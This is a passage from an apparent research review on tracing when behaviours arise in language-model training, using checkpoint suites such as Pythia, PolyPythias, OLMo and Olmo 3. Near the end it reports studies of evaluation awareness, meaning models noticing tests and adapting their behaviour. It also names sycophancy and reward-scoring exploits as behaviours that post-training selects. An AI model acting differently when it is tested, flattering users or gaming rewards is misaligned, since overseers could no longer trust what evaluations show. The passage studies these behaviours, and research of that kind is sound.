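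PolyPythias is the largest public set of repeated runs with closely spaced checkpoints. It adds nine seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for 50 runs in all, each with checkpoints at Pythia's usual steps. The seed determines both the initial weights and the batches. The software shuffles documents before joining them into training sequences, so runs differ in the sequences themselves as well as their order. For the 160-million-parameter model, the release also lists three runs that change only the data seed and three that change only the initial weights, so researchers can study the two effects separately.

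Average accuracy was similar across seeds at nearly every size, and the main periods of learning came at similar steps. The models began giving non-random answers around step 1,000. The amount of linguistic information that probes could recover rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. For these broad measures, a single Pythia run is fairly representative of others trained with the same recipe.

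Individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of questions. Two runs with the same accuracy can therefore differ on more than a third of their answers. The early peak probably doesn't mean that the models had learned the same things, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they were all choosing the same wrong answers.

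Models of this kind may begin to answer science questions around step 1,000 with other seeds too, but the step at which a model learns a particular fact may be specific to its run.

Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4), went badly wrong. Their training loss spiked and their benchmark scores dropped suddenly. No other run's final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Someone who had only seed 3 might have described the drop as a normal stage in such a model's development. Two failures in ten runs also leave the true failure rate at this size very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%.

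Van der Wal and colleagues looked for warning signs in the weights. They computed 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order. The two failed runs entered the third state too early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later returned to earlier states. These departures began long before the runs' benchmark scores fell. But the states could reliably predict a run's final performance only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so the method couldn't have saved much computing time.

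The timing of these changes also varied among the eight stable 410-million-parameter runs. Their first change of state came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, whereas every 160-million-parameter run made its first change at about step 2,000. Runs with similar average accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how their weights developed. The states are only a statistical summary, though, so these differences don't show that abilities appeared at such different times.

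The safest claim from a single run is that this run developed the behaviour within a given interval. A claim about the training recipe requires repeated runs. Howe's 30 seeds provided these for copying in tiny models, but for most behaviours nobody has trained enough of them.

### Why the order of events does not give the cause

Repeating a run with different seeds still can't show why a behaviour arose if every run follows the same plan. As training goes on, the model processes more tokens, the text and learning rate change, and a new stage may begin. These changes happen on the same schedule in every run, so a behaviour that coincides with one of them also coincides with the others.

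*PolyPythias* found that between about steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to match pronouns to the gender of nouns and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words such as "man" in simple test sentences. The two changes may be connected, because a model that tracks gender for grammatical reasons has what it needs to learn gender stereotypes. The preference could also come from word frequency. Earlier research found that language models rely on the overall frequency of words before they learn to use context, so a model early in training would favour male words if they were more common in the training text. Or the two changes may be unrelated. The learning rate was still rising, since warm-up lasts for about 1,430 steps, and many easily learned patterns might have appeared then for that reason alone.

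All three explanations fit the trajectory, and more seeds wouldn't distinguish them, because every run used the same schedule and the same collection of text. But the explanations predict different results if the schedule or the text changes. If word counts are the cause, making female words more common in the early text should reverse the preference while leaving the grammar intact. If the rising learning rate explains the timing, a longer warm-up should delay both changes.

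Mid-training creates a similar problem, as *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) illustrates. Ashoff and Rodu took 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, half from pretraining and half from its three mid-training runs, and compared how each arranged different uses of words such as "break", "cut" and "play" in its internal representations. The arrangement varied between checkpoints without a clear pattern during pretraining, but converged during mid-training.

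The selected text may have taught the model a more orderly set of meanings. But the learning rate fell to zero at the same time, as it did with the April 2024 OLMo, and Ashoff and Rodu connect the convergence with that fall. As a model's updates shrink towards zero, it stops changing, regardless of the text it is trained on. All three mid-training runs combined the selected text with the falling rate, so their agreement doesn't favour either explanation. Two more runs from the last pretraining checkpoint would help separate the explanations, one on the selected text at a constant rate and one on ordinary text with a falling rate.

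Each of these confounds calls for a different comparison.

| What changes along the run | How to separate it from the rest |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Complete runs of different lengths, each with its own full schedule |
| Text in a particular stretch | The same stretch repeated with altered text, or with its batches in another order |
| Learning rate | The same text repeated at a different rate |
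| Stage | The new data without the new schedule, and the new schedule without the new data |

### Resuming a run with one thing changed

A released checkpoint makes most of these tests practical, because a researcher can repeat only the relevant part of the run. The researcher restores the saved training state and continues training from it twice, once following the original plan and once with one thing changed. If these two branches differ more than two unchanged branches would, the change caused the extra difference.

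If the optimizer state is missing, both branches can start with the same fresh optimizer. The restart may disturb training, but it disturbs both branches in the same way.

In the best-known case, reported in *Pythia*, EleutherAI replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training for four models. These were the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI also retrained the 1.4-billion-parameter model with the swap over the last 21% of training, or 63 billion tokens. At Pythia's batch size, the shorter branches lasted about 10,000 steps and the longer one about 30,000. The researchers kept the data order fixed because earlier work had suggested that order alone can affect bias. Training on a different corpus would have changed many other things along with the pronouns.

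The branches also took much less compute than full runs. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 GPU-hours, so repeating 7% of that run would take about 2,300. Repeating 7% of the 410-million-parameter run would take about 180.

EleutherAI measured the effect with two tests of gender bias. In the first, WinoBias, it gave the model a sentence about two people with different occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The score fell for every model size and both branch lengths. In the largest model it fell below 0.5, so the model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite.

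The second test, CrowS-Pairs, counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. This bias also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell only slightly, so the change did little general damage.

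These results are good evidence that pronouns in late training text affect how a model scores on tests of gender bias, but weaker evidence that they affect the bias itself. If half of the stereotyped answers on WinoBias were "her", a model that had learned to answer "her" every time would score 0.5 and appear unbiased. This habit can't fully explain a score below 0.5 on a balanced test, but it could explain much of the fall in the smaller models' scores. Testing the same sentences with both stereotyped and reversed answers, and reporting the results for "him" and "her" separately, would show how much of the fall it explains.

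CrowS-Pairs scores moved up and down during training, and *Pythia* leaves open whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable. Two years later, van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between seeds on their bias tests and suspected that the tests were at fault. EleutherAI compared each branch with the original model and ran only one branch of each length at each model size. Checking the reported effects against the spread between unchanged branches would require more training.

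The explanations for the differences between sizes are even less certain. *Pythia* suggests that larger models showed less stereotyping on WinoBias because they could learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. It also suggests that larger models showed more bias on CrowS-Pairs because their greater capacity led them to learn biased patterns more strongly. Either hypothesis could be right, but both need further testing because they use greater capacity to explain opposite results. The pronoun swap doesn't provide that test, because it changed the text and not the models' capacity.

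The swap also weakened the links between pronouns and gendered nouns. EleutherAI left other gendered words alone, so a passage about a king or a father could now refer to him as "she". Either these weaker links or the larger number of feminine pronouns could have lowered the bias scores. Swapping the nouns as well, or changing pronouns only in sentences without other signs of gender, would help to distinguish the two effects.

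A branch from late in training also can't show how the bias first arose. By then the models had processed more than 230 billion tokens with the original pronouns. The deduplicated models were on their second pass through the data, so they had already processed every altered passage in its original form. The experiment shows that later text can weaken an existing bias. To test whether pronoun frequency produced the bias, a researcher would have to change the text before the bias appeared, perhaps from step 64 or 128 onwards.

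The size of the effect also depends on timing. During the last 7% of training, Pythia's learning rate was only 10% to 11% of its peak, so each altered batch moved the weights much less than it would have earlier, but no training followed that could have undone the change. Comparing the two branches of the 1.4-billion-parameter model doesn't separate these influences, because the longer branch used three times as much altered text and also started earlier, when the learning rate was about 19% of its peak. Branches of equal length from several checkpoints, each followed by the same amount of ordinary text, would show when the model is most sensitive to the change and how long the effect lasts. A branch can also switch to a different stage of training, for example by starting reinforcement learning from a saved pretraining checkpoint.

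## Carrying a finding from small open runs to larger ones

A researcher may find when a behaviour appears in a small open run and confirm its cause by resuming the run with one thing changed. Even then, the result applies only to runs of that kind. To extend it to a much larger run, the researcher needs to know how much larger that run is and whether the behaviour develops the same way as models grow.

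### How far the open runs are from the frontier

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more.

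| Run | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute | Grok 4 estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12B | 0.3T | 2.2 × 10²² | 23,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 4T | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3,000 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13B | 5T | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 |
| K2-65B | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 900 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32B | 6T | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430 |

The last column divides the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, by the compute of each run. The research institute Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's compute at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Comparable estimates for the closed models of 2026 are hard to find, so the gap to the current frontier is uncertain and may well be larger.

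The relevant compute gap is between frontier training and the run a study measured, which is often much smaller than the largest run in the suite. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes, for example, covered the first 78 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter run. This part of the run took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or a millionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Total compute also doesn't determine how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. A run with 23,000 times the compute of Pythia-12B could have about 150 times as many of each, or 23 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as many tokens. A behaviour that depends on the amount of text might appear in one of these runs but not the other.

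The same problem affects comparisons within a suite. Every Pythia model processed 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. A common rule of thumb, the "Chinchilla" ratio, is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a fixed amount of compute. The larger Pythia models were therefore trained closer to that ratio, so a trend across the suite can't be attributed to size alone. Magnusson and colleagues instead gave every model 100 tokens per parameter, but this meant the larger models processed more text. No design can hold both the ratio and the amount of text constant while the size changes.

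Two runs matched by compute can still differ in ways the compute figure doesn't show, such as their total number of weights. Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token, so the formula should count only the active parameters. OLMoE, for example, uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model but has about seven times as many weights in which to store what it learns.

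Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. A model may then learn a behaviour by imitating the model that wrote the text, so when the behaviour appears depends on when that text appears in the run. Pythia's training data dates from before such text was common. Finally, the formula describes only pretraining. Frontier developers may also use a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning, and comparing pretraining runs provides no evidence about behaviours that arise there.

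### What stays the same

Models of different sizes and families learn simple skills in a similar order. Liu and colleagues tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families trained on different text. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first in all of them. Changing letters between upper and lower case came next, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder and chained tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81.

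The preprint's methods section lists nine models, which make 36 pairs, but the preprint reports correlations for 45. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the other nine. This is the size with the faulty files on Hugging Face, but removing its nine correlations raises the mean only from 0.81 to 0.82.

The definition of learning matters much more. The preprint's appendix compares four definitions for the nine listed models.

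| A task counts as learned when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the relative definitions are misleading because a weak model can meet them without being able to do the task. A model whose accuracy never exceeds 10% would count as having learned the task once it reached 5%. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed score for claims about competence. But a fixed score also makes agreement more likely. Liu and colleagues place every task that a model never learns together at the end of its order, and the hardest tasks are likely to be there for most models. Part of the correlation may therefore exist only because some tasks are hard for every model.

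The order is also fairly coarse. The study sampled about 20 checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion tokens, or roughly one every 15 billion tokens for Pythia and one every 50 billion for longer runs. Several early skills can appear between the same two checkpoints. In 22 of 76 cases, a chained task came before at least one of its components, so the rule that chained tasks come after their components has many exceptions.

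The study supports claims about the order of developments in training but not their timing, because the token counts at which models learned the same task varied widely. An onset at 40 billion tokens in a small model is therefore a poor predictor of the token count in a large one.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) offers a better way to align runs. Xia and colleagues studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, obtained from OPT's developers. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train. All used the same text and tokenizer, but batch sizes differed. Xia and colleagues compared the models at the same perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rather than at the same step. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing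 among ten equally likely tokens.

At the same perplexity, models of different sizes made similar predictions. Their accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks also followed perplexity more closely than it followed model size or compute.

Xia and colleagues also looked past the average and tracked individual tokens in text the models had not trained on. They fitted a line to each token's perplexity across the checkpoints and classified it as falling, rising or flat. About 60% of tokens fell into one of these groups. Tokens whose perplexity was flat after the first tenth of training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model were flat in larger models too, and most were prepositions, articles and punctuation. But many of the tokens that were flat in the 175-billion-parameter model still had falling perplexity in the smaller ones, so the larger models seem to learn what the smaller ones learn and then continue.

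A researcher can use this to convert an onset from one size to another. Suppose a small model first passes a test after 200 billion tokens, when its loss is 2.6, and a larger model in the same family reaches a loss of 2.6 after 60 billion tokens. The best guess for the larger model's onset is 60 billion tokens. The conversion works best within one family, because losses on different text or with different tokenizers aren't comparable. It also stops working once the larger model's loss falls below the lowest value the small model reached, which could rule it out for most of a frontier run's training.

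Xia and colleagues also found a case in which larger models pass through a stage where a small model remains. They generated text by subtracting the next-token probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of the 125-million one, discarding negative values and rescaling the rest. This favours words to which the small model assigns a higher probability than the large one does. The resulting text was grammatical but implausible, with phrases such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Early in training, all the models assigned such text increasing probability. The smallest continued to do so, while the larger ones later assigned it less and less. Finished models from the GPT-Neo family, which had trained on different text, differed by size in the same way.

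Taken alone, the smallest model's checkpoints show a steady trend towards fluent nonsense. Extending that trend to a larger model would give the wrong direction, and the small run contains no sign of a reversal.

### Predicting which data will work best

Developers often choose their training data on the assumption that small models can predict large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this directly. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. If a small model trained on collection A beats one trained on collection B, they asked, does A also win at 1 billion parameters? They scored predictions by decision accuracy:

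decision accuracy = pairs with the right winner / all pairs

Results from models with 150 million parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks, correctly predicted which of two collections would do better in the largest models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 collections make 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. The largest models took roughly 45 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter ones, because the number of tokens grew with the number of parameters.

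Fitting a curve to several sizes did no better for the same compute. The main method first predicts the loss L from the compute C, then the accuracy from the loss:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants fitted to the small models. Unlike a ranking at one size, such a curve can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow. But none of the eight versions Magnusson and colleagues tried beat the simple ranking. They conclude that relatively few collections changed places, although noise makes real crossings hard to identify.

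Partly trained models ranked the collections as well as finished models that had used the same compute. *EvoLM* found that a checkpoint does worse than a complete run of the same length, but an unfinished learning-rate schedule probably lowers the scores for all collections by similar amounts, which would leave their ranking unchanged. A comparison between two treatments can therefore carry across runs more easily than either treatment's score.

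How well the method works depends on the benchmark. It could rank the collections on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, using models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its predictions were useful only when they came from partly trained checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

The choice of score also affects how well small models predict the results of larger ones. Small models fail almost every problem on two coding benchmarks, so their accuracy gives no useful ranking. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose to 80%. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. On several benchmarks, this probability was the better predictor when the small models used far less compute than the larger ones, but accuracy was usually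 better once the gap was less than a factor of ten.

These results cover one increase in compute of about 45 times, and errors can accumulate over several such steps. If each step reversed a fifth of the pairs at random, the original ranking would be right for 68% of pairs after two steps and 61% after three. Going from these 1-billion-parameter models to the estimated compute for Grok 4 would take more than three steps. Real reversals probably aren't random, since a collection that wins by a wide margin is likely to keep winning, but nobody has tested the ranking over such a large increase in compute with models that others can examine.

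### What changes with size

Xun tested six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each and reports that larger models' answer scores came to match the correct answers later in training. The 12-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.524, close to chance, to 0.909, and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.569 to 0.896.

These figures don't establish a delay that grows with size. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did best, at 0.968, but Xun had replaced its faulty files, and the replacement may come from a different training run. Without that model, the larger models simply finished higher, since the 1-billion-parameter model levelled off near 0.71. In a test specified in advance, Xun fitted a line to the onset step against the logarithm of the number of parameters. The slope was +0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.87.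 This result is compatible with onset coming later in larger models, coming earlier, or showing no trend with size. A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 counted only as "weak" under the study's own rules.

The preprint has no dependable rule for how far an onset shifts between model sizes, so it is still a warning against applying an onset from one size to another. Progress was uneven even within a size, as about a third of the study's test units went backwards on its measure of development.

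In the same models, a linear probe could read the answer from the hidden states almost perfectly at every size by step 1,000. Xun tested no earlier checkpoint, so step 1,000 is only the latest possible onset for each model, and onset may still depend on size.

Measurements can also become less sensitive as models grow. Xun tried to change the models' answers by adding the probe's direction to their hidden states, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. A random change typically had an effect of 0.033 in the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, and 0.004 in the smallest. The largest effect of the probe direction anywhere in the study was 0.016, which would be detectable in the smallest model but indistinguishable from noise in the largest. Finding an effect only in small models doesn't show that it disappears with size unless the test is equally sensitive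 in large ones.

If a small model memorizes a passage, that is useful evidence that a larger one will too, but a small model's failure to memorize it is much weaker evidence that the larger one won't. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) considered an engineer who wants to know, before paying for a large run, whether the model will memorize specific sensitive passages. They gave each Pythia model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then used each smaller model's results to predict those of the 12-billion-parameter model.

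Precision is the share of the predictor's memorized sequences that the finished 12-billion-parameter model also memorized. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorized sequences that the predictor also memorized.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Pythia-410M, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
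| Pythia-1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Pythia-2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-12B, checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Pythia-12B, checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-12B, checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the smallest model has memorized a passage, the largest almost certainly has too. But the smallest model misses four fifths of the passages the largest memorizes, and even the 1.4-billion-parameter model misses 45%. These misses are the more serious errors for the engineer, because they result in a trained model that can leak the passages. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against using small models to predict what a larger one will memorize.

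The large model's own checkpoints aren't an obvious improvement. At 58% of the compute, the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model has higher recall but lower precision than the large model's checkpoint. This seems to conflict with the finding cited in *Position* that a model's own checkpoints are the better predictors. The comparison is rough because Biderman and colleagues considered only sequences from about the first sixth of training for the checkpoints.

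Some of the misses may also be unrelated to model size. Two 12-billion-parameter runs with different seeds would probably not memorize exactly the same passages. Pythia has no second run at that size to show how much they would differ, so a recall of 0.795 could be a serious failure or close to the best possible.

Small and large models differ most clearly in how they respond when parts of them are disabled. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the right name and raise its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. They disabled enough of these heads to remove 0.5 logits of support for the right name over the wrong one, then measured how much the rest of the network compensated.

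In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the rest of the network restored slightly more than the full 0.5 logits. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost in the output. Matching the damage was essential because disabling the same number of heads does different amounts of harm in models of different sizes.

Much of the repair comes from heads that normally suppress the name the model has just retrieved. When the retrieved signal weakens, they suppress it less, which offsets some of the damage. In the smaller model, these heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the right name's lead. In the largest, they subtract only 0.2, about a twentieth, so easing the suppression can restore much less. The remaining heads also compensate less in the largest model, where they made up 9% of what was still missing, compared with about 80% in the smallest.

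On new sentences, with damage of about 0.8 logits, Gupta and colleagues found no net loss in the models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters had losses of 0.48, 0.56 and 0.58 logits. A researcher with only the three smaller models would have predicted complete repair in the largest, based on three consistent results. Adding the 6.9-billion model would have made the prediction almost exact. The researchers reported the same overall direction in OPT, so the change isn't unique to Pythia.

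### Predicting the largest model from the smaller ones

A researcher can test how far a result carries by setting aside the largest model in a suite and predicting its behavior from the smaller ones. The prediction should specify what is expected to carry over, since the order of events, the number of training tokens before an effect appears, and the size of that effect can change differently with model size. The researcher should record the prediction, with a margin of error, before testing the largest model.

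The prediction then needs a score and a baseline. A natural baseline is to assume that the largest model will behave exactly like the next largest. A fitted trend adds nothing unless it scores better than this. Where repeated runs exist, the agreement between two runs of the same size shows the best score a prediction could reasonably achieve.

The researcher should repeat the test with the two or three largest models set aside, because a change between two sizes can otherwise go unnoticed, as in the repair experiment. Testing another model family shows whether the result depends on one developer's recipe. The report should state how many times more compute the held-out model used than the models used to predict it, and how many times more the run the claim concerns used than the held-out model.

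Liu and colleagues' task order is an example of this, although they calculated the correlations after testing all the models, so these are not true forecasts. The table treats the largest model in each of two families as held out. It compares models within a family at equal numbers of tokens, so their compute and parameter ratios are equal.

| Held-out model | Predictor | Ratio in compute | Rank correlation |
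|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Pythia-1.4B | 9 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-12B | Pythia-410M | 29 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 7B | 2 | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 1B | 13 | 0.72 |

Ignoring ties, a rank correlation of 0.79 means the small model puts roughly four out of five pairs of tasks in the right order. The prediction works in both families but gets worse as the gap in model size grows. The correlation falls faster in OLMo 2, where it is lower at a size ratio of 13 than it is in Pythia at 29.

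When one model is used to predict the order in which another learns tasks, being close in size seems to matter more than coming from the same family. LLM360's Crystal, with 7 billion parameters, predicts the order for OLMo 2 13B with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is 0.72, even though it shares the larger model's developer and general recipe. Amber also predicts Pythia-12B better than Pythia-1.4B does, at 0.90 against 0.82. Small models may do worse partly because they never learn many of the tasks, which leaves those tasks tied at the end of their order. This is discouraging for claims about frontier runs, because open suites can't match them in size.

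The largest ratio in the table is 29. The ratio between the Grok 4 estimate and Pythia-12B is about 23,000, or roughly three more 29-fold increases. The correlations don't show whether agreement would level off or continue to fall over that range. The tasks are also simple enough that a frontier run would probably learn most of them early, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show the order in which it learns later abilities.

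OLMo 2 32B would allow a harder test than either family has had. Its complete run used more than 50 times as much compute as Pythia-12B's, and Liu and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. A researcher could predict its task order from the three smaller OLMo 2 models, publish the prediction, and only then test the checkpoints. Tasks that the smaller models learn late or not at all would be the most informative, because they are the hardest to predict from the existing record.

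## Behaviours that arise in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Many of the behaviours that people most want to explain, such as refusing requests, flattering users, exploiting flaws in a scoring rule and noticing tests, take shape after pretraining. Ordinary text contains examples of these behaviours, but pretraining only rewards a model for predicting that text accurately. In post-training, developers demonstrate or reward the behaviours themselves, sometimes unintentionally. Claims about what training selects are therefore often about post-training, while most released checkpoints come from pretraining.

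Researchers need different evidence to study supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, which researchers can search for the behaviour. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model writes itself, so it can't directly reward a behaviour that the model never shows. If a model shows a behaviour in 0.1% of its answers and writes eight answers to each question, only about 0.8% of questions will produce at least one answer with the behaviour. The behaviours that reinforcement learning strengthens therefore depend on the earlier training stages as well as on the reward.

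### The released checkpoints

The table lists the main series from within post-training. The last three rows are reruns of Ai2's recipe by other groups.

| Model | Stage | Checkpoints | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | Every 20 steps | Apparently none from fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Reinforcement learning | Branches labelled by step | Labels don't give tokens |
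| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | The final few | Earlier ones missing |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | One series per subject | Default files come from different steps |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, rerun | Fine-tuning | 20, starting at step 500 | Nothing between the base model and step 500 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, rerun | Fine-tuning | Steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,252 | Doesn't start from the base model |
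| Olmo 3 32B Think, rerun | Fine-tuning | Steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 | Nothing after step 100 |

Model pages aren't a reliable guide to which checkpoints exist. The page for the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B offered intermediate checkpoints, but StefanHex, in *Remove note about checkpoints (only exist for RLVR)*, reported that a request for step 200 failed and that only the reinforcement-learning model seemed to have any. The same mistake may affect a newer model. Ai2's page for the fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gives step 1,375 as an example checkpoint, and its page for the finished model, *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, gives the same step. Since these are separate training runs, one page may repeat the other's text. According to the finished model's page, a "checkpointing issue" also left only the last few checkpoints of its reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in all of them, they show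 only that it arose earlier.

The RL-Zero runs apply reinforcement learning to the 7B base model without fine-tuning or preference tuning it first. Ettinger and colleagues released four series, for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, but Ai2's Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, describes the general chat series as a mixture of the other three. The default files in Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math* come from step 2,000 and those in *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* from step 3,000, so comparing them mixes the effect of the subject with the effect of longer training. Ai2 later added longer mathematics and code runs under the Olmo 3.1 name.

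Comparing Olmo 3 32B Think with Olmo 3.1 32B Think also isolates the effect of additional reinforcement learning unusually well. After launching Olmo 3, Ai2 resumed the Think model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (about 113,000 GPU-hours), with further passes over the same set of problems. If a behaviour is more common in Olmo 3.1 32B Think, the additional training is therefore the likely cause, though Ai2 made only one such continuation.

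### Tracing talk of being tested

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared Olmo 3 models at the end of each training stage. They collected three answers from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. GPT-5.4 then scored each answer for awareness of being tested, as 0 (none), 1 (weak or ambiguous), 2 (explicit) or 3 (the model adapts its behaviour). The table adds up their percentages. DPO (direct preference optimization) is the form of preference tuning that Ai2 used, and the Think model is the one after reinforcement learning.

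| Stage | 7B, score 1 or more | 7B, score 2 or 3 | 32B, score 1 or more | 32B, score 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50% | 0.34% | 0.90% | 0.53% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.73% | 0.17% | 3.37% | 0.07% |
| DPO | 2.50% | 0.23% | 3.83% | 0.13% |
| Think | 3.23% | 0.20% | 6.10% | 0.13% |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that models talk about being tested more often after fine-tuning, and that the 32B model does so more often again after reinforcement learning, but the increase consists entirely of weak or ambiguous cases. Clear cases were rarer in every post-trained model than in its base model, though the counts are small, at about 16 out of 3,000 answers in the 32B base model and 4 in the Think model. Post-trained models also write out their reasoning at length, so the judge has more text in which to find an ambiguous remark.

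Measurements inside the models also suggest that most of the change happens in fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues computed the direction in each model's hidden states that separates prompts said to come from a real user from prompts said to come from an AI evaluator. The directions were almost identical across the three post-trained stages, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. This direction did little to predict which answers would mention a test, so it can't replace a measure based on the written answers.

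Checkpoints from the end of each stage can't show when during fine-tuning the change happened. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* therefore repeats the first 100 steps of Ai2's fine-tuning of the 32B Think model, using Ai2's prepared data in its original order. It includes checkpoints from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to trace this kind of talk, but the release page gives no results. If the behaviour appeared by step 25, the model would have picked it up almost as soon as it began to imitate the examples, while its absence at step 100 would mean that it needs more of the fine-tuning data.

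The behaviour is so rare that such a test needs many answers. At a true rate of 3.4%, a sample of 300 independent answers would contain about ten cases, with a standard error of one percentage point, which could easily obscure differences between neighbouring checkpoints. With 3,000 answers, the standard error falls to about a third of a percentage point, or somewhat more if answers to the same prompt are correlated.

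A rerun also has to match the original closely enough for the behaviour being studied. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* compares its rerun with Ai2's official model on two chat benchmarks, with another model as judge, and reports a successful reproduction. This is good evidence about general answer quality, but two models could be equally good at chat and still differ in a behaviour that appears in 3% of answers. Someone studying a rare behaviour should measure its rate in the official model and in the rerun's last checkpoint before relying on the earlier checkpoints.

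Researchers also need to check which model a fine-tuning run started from. According to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, Ai2 fine-tuned the 7B Instruct model from the Think model, which had already been fine-tuned on reasoning examples for 42,856 steps. A difference between the base model and the fine-tuned Instruct model could therefore come from either round of fine-tuning.

### Behaviours that rise and fall between stages

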